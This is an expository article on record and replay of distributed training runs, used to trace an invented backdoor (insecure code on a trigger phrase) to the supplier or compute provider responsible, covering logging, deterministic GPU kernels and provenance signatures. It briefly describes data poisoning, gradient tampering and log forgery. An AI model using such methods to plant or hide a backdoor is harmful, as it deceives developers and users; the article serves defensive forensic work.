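# Record and replay of distributed training runs to trace a harmful model behaviour to its contributor

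## What replaying a training run means, and what it would have to show

Record and replay is an old method of debugging software. While a program runs, a recorder logs every unpredictable input, such as the timing of its threads, the messages that arrive over a network and the random numbers it draws. An engineer can then use the log to repeat the run bit-exactly (identical in every binary digit) and stop it at any point to inspect the program's state. The method suits bugs that appear rarely and are hard to reproduce.

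Training a neural network is also a program run, though a very large one that is spread over many machines and takes input from many parties. If the finished model behaves harmfully, its developer will want to know what in the run caused the behaviour and whose input it was. A contributor here is anyone whose input shaped the model. Replay can help find the contributor responsible, but by itself it proves less than the comparison with ordinary debugging suggests.

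### How a debugger replays an ordinary program

Engineers at Mozilla built the debugger rr to catch intermittent failures in tests of the Firefox browser. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that rr relies on processors being mostly deterministic, meaning that the same instructions from the same starting state give the same result. rr therefore doesn't need to log the computation itself. It logs only what enters the program from outside and the few things inside that vary from run to run, then recomputes the rest during replay.

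rr records at the boundary between the program and the operating system's kernel. When the program requests the contents of a file or some random bytes (an example from *back to the futurre*, a developer's 2015 blog post about rr), rr saves the result. During replay, it halts the program at the same request and writes the saved bytes into memory instead of calling the kernel again. Threads are harder to replay because two threads on different processor cores can write to the same memory in either order. rr avoids this problem by running only one thread at a time and logging the exact point of every switch, which it identifies from a hardware count of the program's branches and the contents of the processor's registers.

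A developer who has recorded a program's run can trace a wrong value back to its source. The rr project page gives the example of a Firefox layout object whose width is 12,000, which the developer knows is wrong. The developer sets a watch on that location in memory, runs the recording in reverse, and reaches the line of code that changed the width from 11,220. A single instruction wrote the bad value, so finding it more or less ends the search. Tracing a trained model's behaviour is harder because each training step adjusts nearly all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A watch on the weights would therefore halt the replay at every step.

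*To Catch a Failure*, by O'Callahan, Huey and colleagues, describes record and replay as "all or nothing" because if the recorder misses a single source of variation, the replay will probably diverge from the state the engineer wanted to inspect.

rr itself cannot record training on GPUs, the parallel processors that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. It disables a program's direct access to the GPU, since hardware outside the recording could otherwise change shared memory unseen. TotalView's *ReplayEngine and CUDA*, a manual page for another replay debugger, describes a similar limit: the tool records the program on the host machine but returns an error when a user tries to replay a GPU thread. Running one thread at a time would be ruinous in any case. In the tests by O'Callahan and colleagues, recording took less than twice the normal time on four workloads but nearly eight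 times as long on a parallel software build, and training is far more parallel than that. Anyone who wants to replay a training run has to rebuild the method one level up, with the training step in the place of the processor instruction.

### What happens in one training step

A training step starts from a training state, which consists of the model's weights $\theta_t$ and the internal values $\Omega_t$ of the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights. The step consumes some number $K$ of microbatches, small groups of training examples that one device processes at a time. In the forward pass the model makes its predictions for a microbatch $b_{t,k}$, and a loss function $L$ turns their errors into a single number. The backward pass then computes the gradient of that loss: for each weight, how much the loss would change if the weight moved slightly. The step averages the gradients and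 hands the result to the optimizer, along with the current learning rate $\eta_t$, which sets the size of the adjustment:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t;\, b_{t,k}), \qquad (\theta_{t+1}, \Omega_{t+1}) = U(\theta_t, \Omega_t, g_t, \eta_t).$$

The widely used optimizer AdamW keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. Through those averages, an example used at step 100 still affects the weight updates at step 101 and beyond, with fading strength. Two models with equal weights but different averages would diverge at the next step. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, therefore counts a replay as exact only if both the weights and the optimizer's values match.

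Everything on the right-hand side of the two equations either comes from the previous step or enters from outside. If the developer saves one starting state and logs the outside inputs, they can recompute the remaining states. rr works on the same principle.

Fixing the random seed, a common precaution, is not enough to make a training run replayable. *Checkpointing and Deterministic Training for Deep Learning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied record and replay to neural networks, partly so that investigators could hold an attacker accountable for a tampered model. In the worst case it reports, two training runs with the same program and seed produced image classifiers that scored 28% and 48% on images altered to fool them, though both scored about 87% on ordinary images. The threads shared one random-number generator, so the numbers each example received depended on which thread reached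 the generator first. The usual checkpoints (saved copies from which a run can resume) did not help either, because the standard tools saved only the model's parameters.

Training a large model takes many devices at once. In data-parallel training, each device computes gradients for its own microbatches, and the devices then combine them in an operation called a collective, which here sums the gradients. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, trained a model of 1.61 billion parameters on 48 GPUs in six machines, with 288 microbatches per step in the main phase. They replay a step on a single device, which processes the 48 GPUs' microbatches one after another and adds the gradients in the order the cluster used. The order matters because computers round after each addition, so a different order can change the last digits. Summing the gradients makes an investigator's work harder,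 because the total doesn't show which examples, or which machine, contributed what.

Federated learning trains a model without the data leaving their owners. *FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) describes a round of this training. A server sends the current model to a set of clients, each client trains it on local data and returns the new weights, and the server averages these into the next model. Some clients miss rounds because a connection drops or a battery runs low. The server receives each client's weights and a few reported figures, such as the training loss, but never the examples. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, it can recover only the sum of the clients' updates.

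### Three kinds of contributor

A data supplier provides examples. A compute provider receives a training state and some examples, runs a calculation on its machines, and returns the result. A federated client both supplies the examples and runs the calculation, where the server cannot observe either.

These roles allow different kinds of harm. A supplier can plant examples that teach the model a hidden response to some phrase, usually called a backdoor. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a study of outsourced training, lists several things a dishonest compute provider can do: skip steps, shrink batches, change the learning rate, or insert a backdoor by altering the gradients directly. Harm can also be accidental, as in a hypothetical case from Gill and colleagues where a hospital sends in a poor model because inexperienced staff mislabelled its X-rays.

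What a replay can reveal about each contributor depends on what the recorder logs as input and what the replay recomputes. If the recorder logs each compute provider's gradient as an input, the way rr logs the result of a file request, the replay will feed a doctored gradient back in and match the original run perfectly. If the recorder logs the training examples instead and the replay recomputes the gradient from them, a doctored gradient will show up as a mismatch. Developers have this choice with compute providers because anyone with the same inputs can in principle redo the calculation. A data supplier's examples always come from outside the run, so recomputation can't show whether the supplier was honest. In ordinary federated training, the client's entire update also comes from outside. FedDebug, the tool that Gill and colleagues built, therefore records what reaches the server and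 lets a developer step through the rounds without rerunning the training inside any client.

### An invented case

A single example makes the rest of the investigation easier to follow. The example and all its figures are invented.

A developer trains a model of one billion parameters for 20,000 steps, with 16 microbatches per step, or 320,000 microbatches in total. The training data come from 64 suppliers, and one microbatch may mix examples from several of them. Eight compute providers each process two microbatches per step. After release, users discover that the model writes insecure code on 90% of prompts that contain a certain trigger phrase and on 1% of other prompts. The developer has kept a log of the run and wants to know which of the 72 contributors, if any, caused the difference.

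### Three questions that are easily confused

"Can we trace the behaviour?" might mean any of the following:

- Did the recorded run produce this model?
- Which contributor's input entered at which step?
- Would the behaviour be absent without that input?

To answer the question about the run with an exact replay, the developer loads the starting state, feeds in the logged inputs, recomputes all 20,000 steps and compares the result with the released model. An exact match is possible at this scale, at least on one GPU. Abdullah X replayed a training run of a model with 2,775,208,960 parameters, and all of them came out identical, as did the optimizer's values. In the invented case, a match would mean that the logged data and the declared arithmetic are enough to account for every weight. If one of the eight providers had slipped in an altered gradient, the recomputed model would generally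 differ from the released one. After ruling out harmless rounding differences, the developer would have reason to examine the providers' machines.

A match between the replay and the original run does not clear any of the 64 suppliers. Xia and colleagues exclude harmful examples already in the agreed dataset from their audit, because a provider that trains faithfully on poisoned data has done what it promised. Donaghy and colleagues likewise caution that auditing their own model can expose a backdoor that came in through undisclosed data but does not remove bias in the disclosed data. The replayed model will write insecure code on 90% of trigger prompts, as the original does, whatever caused the behaviour.

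Resuming a run from a checkpoint can reproduce a fault repeatedly without identifying its cause. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes a 375-billion-parameter model whose loss kept jumping near step 200,520 of training. The monitoring software resumed the run from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, but training got past the fault only after a rollback to step 200,000. The repeats showed where the fault appeared, but not whether the data, the training state or something else caused it.

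The developer needs a good log to find out whose input entered where, and the weights cannot replace it. Abdullah X notes that his definition of an exact replay does not imply that a set of weights reveals whether training ever used a particular record. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) build a cryptographic log for this purpose, which combines compact fingerprints of the weights with occasional replays. A verifier with access to the training data can use it to show whether a run used a given sample.

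Even a complete log of the run may begin too late to show where the training data came from. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (Chang and Zhu, 2026), which studies machine-generated training data, gives a counterexample. In one history, a source generates a training item. In another, a different source generates the identical item and someone later attaches the first source's name to it. If the stored record contains only the item, the dataset, the run and the behaviour, no later analysis can tell the two histories apart. In the invented case, "supplier 17" in the log must therefore identify where the examples really came from, not just the folder where someone found them.

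Suppose it does, and the log places supplier 17's examples in 4,000 microbatches, a few hundred of which pair the trigger phrase with insecure code. That is a strong lead, but it shows only that the examples were present, not that they caused the behaviour. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes an experiment on sudden jumps in the training loss. The researchers skipped the batches with abnormally high loss and restored the earlier optimizer state, which should have fixed the problem if those batches were to blame, but the jumps came back later. They concluded that the instability lay in the model's weights and optimizer values, and that the batches present at the time were a symptom. A loss spike is different from a backdoor, but blaming whatever data was present at the time is the same reasoning error in both cases. Chang and Zhu can use their records to tie two training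 runs to the exact 182 items each one used and to the outputs that followed, but they say this does not establish which item caused any behaviour.

To find out whether the behaviour would have appeared without supplier 17, the developer has to repeat the run without that supplier's input. In this counterfactual replay, the developer removes one contributor's input, keeps everything else as recorded, and tests the resulting model on the same prompts. If the rate of insecure code on trigger prompts falls from 90% to around 1%, the behaviour depended on supplier 17's examples in this run. If it stays at 90%, the examples were not necessary, but they could still have been sufficient. Two suppliers might have sent similar material, each enough to create the backdoor alone, in which case the backdoor would remain after removing either one.

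"Without that input" also needs a definition. Abdullah X compared three ways of deleting the same records from a run of a smaller model: leaving their places in the batches empty, dropping them so that the batches shrink, and repacking the remaining examples into new batches. In all four deletions he tried, the second and third methods gave different weights from the first. None of the three is wrong, but the developer has to choose one before looking at the result.

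The counterfactual also depends on exact replay. Xu and colleagues saw a gap of 20 percentage points between two runs with nothing removed. With that much variation between runs, a 20-point fall after removing supplier 17 would prove very little. If a replay with nothing removed reproduces the original model bit for bit, the developer can attribute any difference to the removal. Removing each supplier in turn would take up to 64 further training runs.

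## What to record while the model trains

A replay can use only what the recorder saved and what the training program can recompute from it, so the developer has to choose what to log before the run starts. A replayable log needs:

- the identifiers of the examples in each microbatch, in order, because the same examples in a different order produce different weights;
- the random seeds, which fix draws such as dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training);
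- the learning rate, which usually changes over the run;
- the accumulation boundaries, the points where the program stops adding up gradients and updates the weights;
- the number of each optimizer step, because AdamW's arithmetic depends on how many steps it has taken;
- the software and hardware versions, since another version may round differently;
- at least one checkpoint to start from;
- hashes of the training state. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code, so the developer can compare two states without storing both.

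### Random numbers that survive parallel training

Some early recorders for neural network training worked at the boundary with the operating system, much as rr does. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models*, intercepted the training program's requests for random bytes, saved the bytes, and returned the same ones during replay. The saved bytes took up 13 to 38 KB per model, and saving them caused no statistically significant delay. Training still took 24% to 114% longer, mainly because the researchers had to replace fast GPU operations with slower deterministic ones. They reproduced six public image classifiers and a Huawei model that forecasts energy use. They checked that predictions and training losses were identical, which is a weaker test than checking that the weights match bit for bit.

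Saved bytes help only if the program uses the resulting random numbers in the same order each time. Threads that share a generator can break that order, as in the runs that Xu and colleagues studied. Their tool, DETrain, gives each training example its own generator, seeded from the example's identifier and the number of the current pass through the data, so the order in which threads run doesn't affect the random numbers each example gets. DETrain also saves the state of the generators at each checkpoint. During replay, it repeats the earlier shuffles without redoing the slow gradient calculations, so it doesn't need to save the shuffled dataset. In tests on a server with one GPU, two full runs and four restarts from checkpoints ended with the same weights for each of 29 models.

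Donaghy and colleagues remove the running generator altogether. They compute each random value directly from the seed $s$ and a position $i$:

$$x_i = f(s, i).$$

An ordinary random number generator has to pass through its first 999 states to reach the thousandth, and the number of values each device has drawn depends on how the cluster divided the work. With $f$, any device can compute the thousandth value without computing the earlier ones. A replay on one GPU therefore draws the same random numbers as the original run did on many, and it can start in the middle of the run.

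### A data order that does not depend on the machines

The order of the examples can also depend on the number of devices. Given the same seed, a conventional data loader usually repeats its order only if that number stays the same. If a compute provider dropped out halfway through a run, the seed would no longer be enough to recover the order.

Donaghy and colleagues fix the order before they divide the work. One random generator chooses which source supplies the next document. Others shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The program joins the chosen documents into one long stream and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. With $R$ devices numbered from 0, device $r$ takes window $m$ whenever

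$$m \bmod R = r.$$

Suppose each microbatch in the invented case is one window. The first step uses windows 0 to 15, and provider 3 processes windows 3 and 11. If only four providers remained, provider 3 would process windows 3, 7, 11 and 15, but the step would still use the same 16 windows.

To resume the stream, the program needs only a small saved position: how many documents it has taken from each source, how many times it has gone through each source, the state of the generator that chooses between sources, and any leftover tokens.

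The drawback of this arrangement for tracing a contributor is that the replay can succeed without any information about who processed which window. If the number of providers changes during the run, the developer has to log every assignment separately. Otherwise an investigator might find a doctored gradient for window 11 and be unable to tell who sent it.

### Thirty-two bytes per microbatch

Abdullah X draws up a complete plan of the run before training begins, then writes a 32-byte record for each microbatch as training proceeds.

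| Field | Bytes | Use during replay |
|---|---:|---|
| Tag for the ordered example identifiers | 8 | Checks that the full list, kept in a separate file, matches this record |
| Random seed | 8 | Restores the random draws for this microbatch |
| Learning rate | 4 | Gives the optimizer the value it used originally |
| Optimizer step | 4 | Assigns the gradient to the right update |
| Microbatch length | 2 | Checks the size of the microbatch |
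| Flags | 2 | Mark the last microbatch before an update |
| Checksum | 4 | Reveals accidental damage to the record |

The seed comes from a hash of a base seed and the microbatch's number, so it too depends only on position. The program resets its random generators to this seed before every microbatch. The plan also rounds each learning rate to a 32-bit number before training, so that the original run and the replay use the same value.

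An eight-byte tag is too short to hold the identifiers, so they go into a separate manifest, which in Abdullah X's three runs was five to eleven times the size of the records. For a model of 160 million parameters, the 5,064 records occupied 162,048 bytes and the manifest 1,134,250 bytes, together 0.2% of the size of one checkpoint. The share was 0.037% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 0.019% for a fine-tuning run of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. These percentages exclude any further checkpoints and the training data. The developer also has to keep the data in exactly the form the model received it, because an identifier is useless without the example it refers to.

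None of the seven fields identifies the contributor. Abdullah X built the log to delete examples whose identifiers were already known, so he did not need that information. The developer in the invented case needs two more tables, one linking each example to its supplier and one linking each microbatch to its compute provider.

The developer records the software and hardware once per run. Abdullah X fixes the revisions of the model and data, the software versions, the GPU, the number format, and the settings that force deterministic operations. Even a full list of versions can miss details that affect the model. Chen and colleagues found that loading the same two libraries, Keras and TensorFlow, in two different ways produced two different models, each repeatable. It is therefore safer to keep the training code and the whole software environment, for example as a virtual machine.

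### What the log costs and what it allows later

In the invented case, a checkpoint takes 12 GB because it stores each of the billion weights and AdamW's two running averages for that weight, at four bytes per number. A gradient takes 4 GB.

| What the developer keeps | Size | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---:|---|
| 320,000 records of 32 bytes | about 10 MB | Replay the run from the start, given the manifest, the data and the starting state |
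| A checkpoint every 500 steps, 40 in all | 480 GB | Start within 500 steps of any point, and replay several stretches at once |
| A 32-byte hash of every provider's gradient at every step | about 5 MB | Find which provider's gradient differs from a recomputed one |
| Every provider's gradient at every step (8 × 4 GB × 20,000) | about 640 TB | Measure how the gradient differs, and inspect it directly |

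The manifest would add only around 110 MB, assuming the same rate as in Abdullah X's Llama run, about 350 bytes for each microbatch of eight examples.

Checkpoints mainly save time, because without them an investigator interested in step 15,000 would have to recompute every earlier step. Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint every 100 steps. At that rate, the invented case would produce 200 checkpoints, totalling 2.4 TB.

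Storing every gradient is harder to justify. If the developer keeps only the combined result of each step, a mismatch during replay could have come from any of the eight providers. Storing a hash of each provider's gradient narrows that to one provider and takes 5 MB, compared with 640 TB for the full gradients. But this works only if the arithmetic is bit-exact, because a harmless difference in the last digit changes a hash as completely as an attack does. A full gradient would show the investigator how large the difference was. A developer who expects rounding differences could keep full gradients for a random sample of steps and hashes for the rest, though an attack confined to the steps with only hashes would be harder to distinguish from rounding.

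Hashing also takes time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing a 1.6-billion-parameter model on a CPU takes up to 26 seconds. At that rate, hashing after each of 20,000 steps would add six days to the run. Their GPU version was up to 269 times faster. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar method for use during fine-tuning, in which the GPU splits each large array into chunks and hashes them in parallel, and the CPU then hashes the list of results.

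*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to keep fewer checkpoints. At the end of each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a single hash that covers all the checkpoints from that pass. A random draw then decides which stretches of the run a verifier will check, and the trainer keeps the checkpoints for those stretches and deletes the others. The method is better suited to catching cheating promptly than to investigating a model after release, when the checkpoints nearest the suspicious step may be gone. An investigator who regenerated a deleted checkpoint by replay could still use the hashes to confirm that it matched the original.

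### Tying an entry to a contributor

A supplier's name in a database is weak evidence of who supplied the data, since anyone with access can change the name. A digital signature is stronger evidence. The supplier computes it from the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data.

Training complicates this check because it shuffles examples from many suppliers together. Gan and Ghodsi attach a supplier identifier and a hash to every example. Each supplier signs one total for its whole dataset $S$, which adds up the hashes $h(x)$ of the separate examples:

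$$H(S) = \sum_{x \in S} h(x) \bmod q.$$

Here $q$ is a fixed number that keeps the total short. Since order doesn't affect the total, the program can keep a running sum for each supplier as the shuffled batches go by. After a full pass through the data, it compares each sum with the supplier's signed total. A missing, extra or altered example would make the two differ. If the developer filters out some examples, the program can subtract their hashes from the signed total. The hashes and identifiers added 5% and 6.5% to the storage of two small datasets. A matching total confirms which examples the run used, but the developer still needs the manifest to find out when it used them.

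The supplier might later deny having sent the data, or the developer might claim to have received something else. *Attestream* (2026), a system for distributing training data, has both sides sign the hash of each delivery, which settles either dispute. Compute providers could similarly sign the number of each microbatch together with hashes of the training state they received and the gradient they returned.

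Data can also change inside the developer's pipeline. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on tampered audio data, proposes that each stage of the pipeline sign its output before the next stage uses it. It also combines the identifier, label and file hashes of every example into a Merkle tree, built by hashing items in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one root hash remains. Changing a single label changes the root. Without such a record, an employee could relabel supplier 17's examples after delivery and the supplier would be blamed.

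The log also needs protection from tampering. In the prototype from *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), every entry includes the hash of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain and a checking program can find the first break. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a similar chain for training, in which each entry contains the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, and a hash-like commitment to the updated weights. But a developer who controls the whole log could rewrite it and recompute every hash. Abdullah X acknowledges that his own hashes do not protect against this. Sending the latest hash to an outside party during the run would make such a rewrite detectable.

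Liu and Sharma sign a chain in which each entry links the training state before an update, the data used, and the state afterwards. On a model of about two billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The security of this fast version depends on the assumption that the trainer cannot extract or alter the disguised program that produces the signatures.

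An unbroken chain shows that nobody edited the record afterwards, but not that the claimed training produced it. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. A developer could write false entries from the first step, and someone would have to recompute at least some of the steps to catch them.

### How a missing link blames the wrong party

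*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between data provenance (where data came from) and data lineage (what happened to it afterwards). An investigator needs both, because ordinary data preparation can separate an example from the people who supplied it.

Deduplication is one way to lose track of who supplied a document. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that removing exact copies from an open language model's web data, with one copy of each document kept arbitrarily, eliminated 66% of the documents. Suppose that suppliers 17 and 23 both send a document that pairs the trigger phrase with insecure code, and the pipeline happens to keep supplier 17's copy. The log now names only supplier 17. If the developer removes that supplier's examples from the final dataset and replays the run, the backdoor may disappear, and supplier 17 will look solely responsible. But if supplier 17 had never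 taken part, the pipeline would have kept supplier 23's copy, and the backdoor would probably have appeared anyway.

A supplier can affect training even if the pipeline discards its copy of a document. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of Portuguese text, gives a document more weight if it had more copies, up to a limit, and developers can use those weights to repeat the document more often in training. The software can instead keep every duplicate and label it with its group. A developer who also stored the supplier's name with each duplicate would have a record of everyone who supplied the text.

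Filtering needs a similar record. If the developer logs which examples each version of the filter rejected, an investigator can work out what the dataset would have contained under a different rule or without a particular supplier.

If a language model rewrites training documents, it may also be the source of a harmful behaviour. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which presents a model for industrial purchasing, used Qwen3-Max to rewrite documents in ten genres and eight styles. Its account of the data lists the exact revision of Qwen3-Max and the hash of the prompt as not available. If a rewriting model introduced insecure code, a log that linked the new text only to the original document would lead investigators to blame the original supplier. To avoid this, the developer should store the source document, the prompt, the rewriting model's version and its output.

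*Tracing the Roots* (2026) reports that developers usually derive the datasets for later stages of training from one another rather than building them from scratch, and that most of these connections go undocumented. The researchers use AI agents to reconstruct the connections. This can produce good leads, but an inferred connection is weaker evidence than a signature made at the time.

A complete set of links can still lead to the wrong person if someone used a false identity. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines C2PA, a standard for signed records of where images and other media came from. A valid signature ties the record to a key and rules out later changes, but the signed statement can still be false. If an attacker steals supplier 17's key, every check will point to supplier 17. Gan and Ghodsi also describe an attack on datasets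 that consist of web links. The attacker buys an expired domain and replaces the files there. If the log named only the publisher of the list, the developer would blame the publisher. The developer could detect the replacement by comparing the files with hashes from when the publisher made the list, but finding out who made the change would require the domain's ownership records.

One person can also contribute under several false identities. If that person sends similar material as suppliers 17 and 23, removing one supplier at a time may make both look innocent. *Attestream* leaves a related problem open. A recipient can pass data through a colluding partner, and *Attestream*'s signed records do not reliably extend beyond direct business partners.

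### Runs that nobody logged

If the developer kept the code, the data and the starting state of an unlogged run, an investigator may be able to guess the rest. Programmers often choose seeds such as 0 or 42, so the investigator can try those. A bit-exact match with the released weights would be very strong evidence that the guess was right, but a mismatch would be much less informative because the seed, the data order or a software version could be wrong.

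Some lost information can't be recovered by guessing. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a training program read 16 random bytes from the operating system, which have $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible values. If the order of the examples depended on thread timing, there may be no seed to recover. The providers' separate gradients are also lost. If deduplication discarded the names of the other suppliers, replay can't recover them.

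Statistical methods can recover the rough order of known training data from saved checkpoints, because language models briefly fit the examples they have just seen more closely than others. Liu and Sharma point out that this does not rule out additional data the developer never declared, where a backdoor could be hidden.

Logging that starts partway through training still helps with the steps that follow. Abdullah X started from published checkpoints whose earlier training he had not recorded, and his replays are exact from that point on. If a checkpoint already contained a backdoor, replaying the later steps could not show who put it there.

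## Making GPU arithmetic repeat on the same cluster

A complete log records the inputs to each training step, but two runs with identical inputs can still end with different weights. GPUs split long sums into pieces and add the pieces in whatever order is fastest, and a different order can change the last digits of the result. Until the developer in the hypothetical case removes this variation, a mismatch between a gradient's original and recomputed hashes is weak evidence against the provider who sent it.

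### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits. That is enough for every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, but just above that point only the even numbers fit. The sum $2^{24}+1$ therefore rounds back to $2^{24}$, and the same three numbers can give two answers:

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the sum of three or more numbers can depend on how they are grouped. Swapping two numbers does not change their sum, because $a+b$ and $b+a$ round the same way. Even counting $a+b$ and $b+a$ as one, the developer could combine the gradients from the eight compute providers in 135,135 ways.

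Shorter number formats round more coarsely. Much of the arithmetic in training uses BF16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. GPUs often add in 32 bits and round to BF16 when they store a total or send it to another GPU, so the result also depends on where in the sum that rounding happens. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the order of addition matters most. Other factors it lists include the precision of the partial sums and whether the GPU fuses a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds only once.

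Adding numbers in a fixed order doesn't have to be slow. Adding $n$ numbers one after another takes $n-1$ steps, each waiting for the last. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, takes only $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds. For 1,024 numbers, that is 10 rounds instead of 1,023 steps. GPUs already work roughly this way. Each thread adds the values it holds, groups of 32 threads combine their totals, and then the groups combine theirs. The slowdown from making results repeatable comes mostly from existing software, which varies the grouping to keep every part of the GPU busy.

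### Attention gradients that arrive in any order

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let each token draw on information from other tokens. The model compares one token's query (a list of numbers) with the other tokens' keys and uses the results to weight their values. In the backward pass, FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation of attention, gives each GPU core a block of keys and values, so many cores add to the gradient of the same query.

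By default, FlashAttention-3 uses atomic additions to sum gradients in the backward pass. An atomic addition lets only one core at a time update a number in memory, so no addition is lost, but the cores add in whatever order they finish. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same backward pass ten times on identical inputs. The largest deviation in the gradients averaged $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ when every token could attend to every other, and $4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ when each could attend only to earlier tokens, as in most language models. The deviation was zero in FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode.

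The deterministic mode makes the cores add in a fixed order, so a core that finishes early has to wait. This lowered the throughput of attention's backward pass by up to 37.9%. A whole training run would lose less throughput, because attention's backward pass is only part of each step.

Much of the waiting is avoidable. If two cores both start with query block 0, core 1 can't add its result until core 0 has added its own. If core 1 starts with block 1 instead, and the two cores then swap, neither has to wait. Block 0 always receives core 0's contribution first and block 1 always receives core 1's first, so the result is just as repeatable. Qiang and colleagues' scheduler, DASH, extends this idea to all the cores. When tokens attend only to earlier tokens, some key blocks involve far more queries than others, so DASH also pairs key blocks that involve many queries with those that involve few.

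The researchers model the time for this second case with $n$ cores and $m$ attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism. If computing one block takes time $c$ and adding its result takes time $r$, then

$$T_{\text{fixed order}} \approx mn(c+r) + (n-1)r, \qquad T_{\text{DASH}} = \frac{m(n+1)(c+r)}{2}.$$

With many cores, the second time is about half the first. Real GPUs gained much less, because cores need time to signal to one another and the more complicated schedule can overflow a core's fastest memory. On NVIDIA's H800, DASH made the backward pass of attention at most 1.28 times as fast as the existing deterministic mode, and it was slightly slower than that mode with full attention and sequences of 16,384 tokens. Across a whole transformer block, forward and backward, the average speedup was about 5%. The 37.9% loss and the 1.28-fold speedup are both maxima, possibly from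 different settings, so multiplying them would not give the remaining loss.

Another way to avoid the waiting is to use more memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI on two large language models, describes giving each core its own buffer for attention gradients. A later step adds the buffers in a fixed order.

### Kernels that change with the workload

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, and hundreds of kernels can often perform the same matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library selects one from the dimensions of the matrices, using unpublished rules. Other software uses an autotuner, which times many versions and keeps the fastest. If a replay repeats the timing, a different version may win and add the numbers in a different order, even with the same model and data. To prevent this, the developer can save the winning configurations with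 the log or turn autotuning off.

Yang and colleagues found a less restrictive solution. Their checker compares compiled kernels and proves, where it can, that two of them produce the same bits, so an autotuner can search for speed within a group of matching kernels. Some settings are safe to vary. For example, the number of data loads a kernel starts in advance affects when the numbers arrive but not the order in which the kernel adds them. They also rebuilt cuBLAS's matrix multiplication in Triton, an open programming language for GPUs. Their version matched the original bit for bit on three NVIDIA GPU models, apart from a bug they found in cuBLAS. An investigator could use such a reconstruction to see the order in which a closed library adds numbers.

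Batch size can also change the grouping. Each number in the product of two matrices is a sum of many products. When a small batch has too few of these sums to give every core its own, libraries often use a method called split-K, in which several cores share one sum and then combine their parts. The result for one example can then depend on how many other examples are in the batch.

Batch-invariant kernels remove this dependence by giving an example the same result whatever else the GPU processes with it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), which dealt with models that give different answers to the same question, made these kernels well known. Yang and colleagues report that their matrix multiplication throughput is about 20% lower than cuBLAS's. Giving up split-K should slow training less because, as Qiang and colleagues point out, training's large batches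 usually fill the GPU without it.

A plain replay keeps every microbatch the same size, so it doesn't strictly need batch invariance. A replay without supplier 17 might need it, because removing that supplier's examples could shrink the microbatches. The library may then switch to another kernel, which would change the arithmetic for the other 63 suppliers' examples. The developer can avoid this by leaving the removed examples' places empty.

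DeepSeek-AI wanted deterministic, batch-invariant kernels so that results would match bit for bit from early training to deployment. It replaced cuBLAS with its own library and dropped split-K in most places. One multiplication, with an output only 24 numbers wide, still needed split-K to run fast at small batch sizes. For that multiplication, the kernel writes out each partial sum separately, and another kernel adds them in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overall overhead as minimal and says that the new matrix multiplications match or beat standard split-K in most major scenarios. This is encouraging for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is the developer's own description, not a measured slowdown for a full run.

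### Sums divided among GPUs

Large models need many GPUs, and the parallelism layout decides which numbers each GPU adds before it combines its total with the others. Take one output $y_j$ of a weight matrix, which is a sum of $K$ products. If two GPUs each hold half of the matrix's rows, each computes half of the sum:

$$y_j = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K/2} x_k w_{kj}}_{\text{GPU 0}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=K/2+1}^{K} x_k w_{kj}}_{\text{GPU 1}}.$$

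Four GPUs would round four partial sums instead of two. Dividing the matrix by columns avoids this, because each GPU then computes complete outputs that don't need to be added across GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, explain that developers still use both methods because a layer divided by columns produces its outputs in the pieces that a following layer divided by rows needs, which saves communication.

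Other ways of dividing the work affect other sums:

| What the GPUs divide | Usual name | Sum whose grouping changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Data parallelism | The gradient of each weight |
| Rows of a weight matrix | Tensor parallelism | Each output of that matrix |
| A long sequence of tokens | Context parallelism | Each token's attention over the others |
| Specialised parts of a layer, called experts | Expert parallelism | The combined output of a token's experts |
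| Whole layers | Pipeline parallelism | None in the forward pass |

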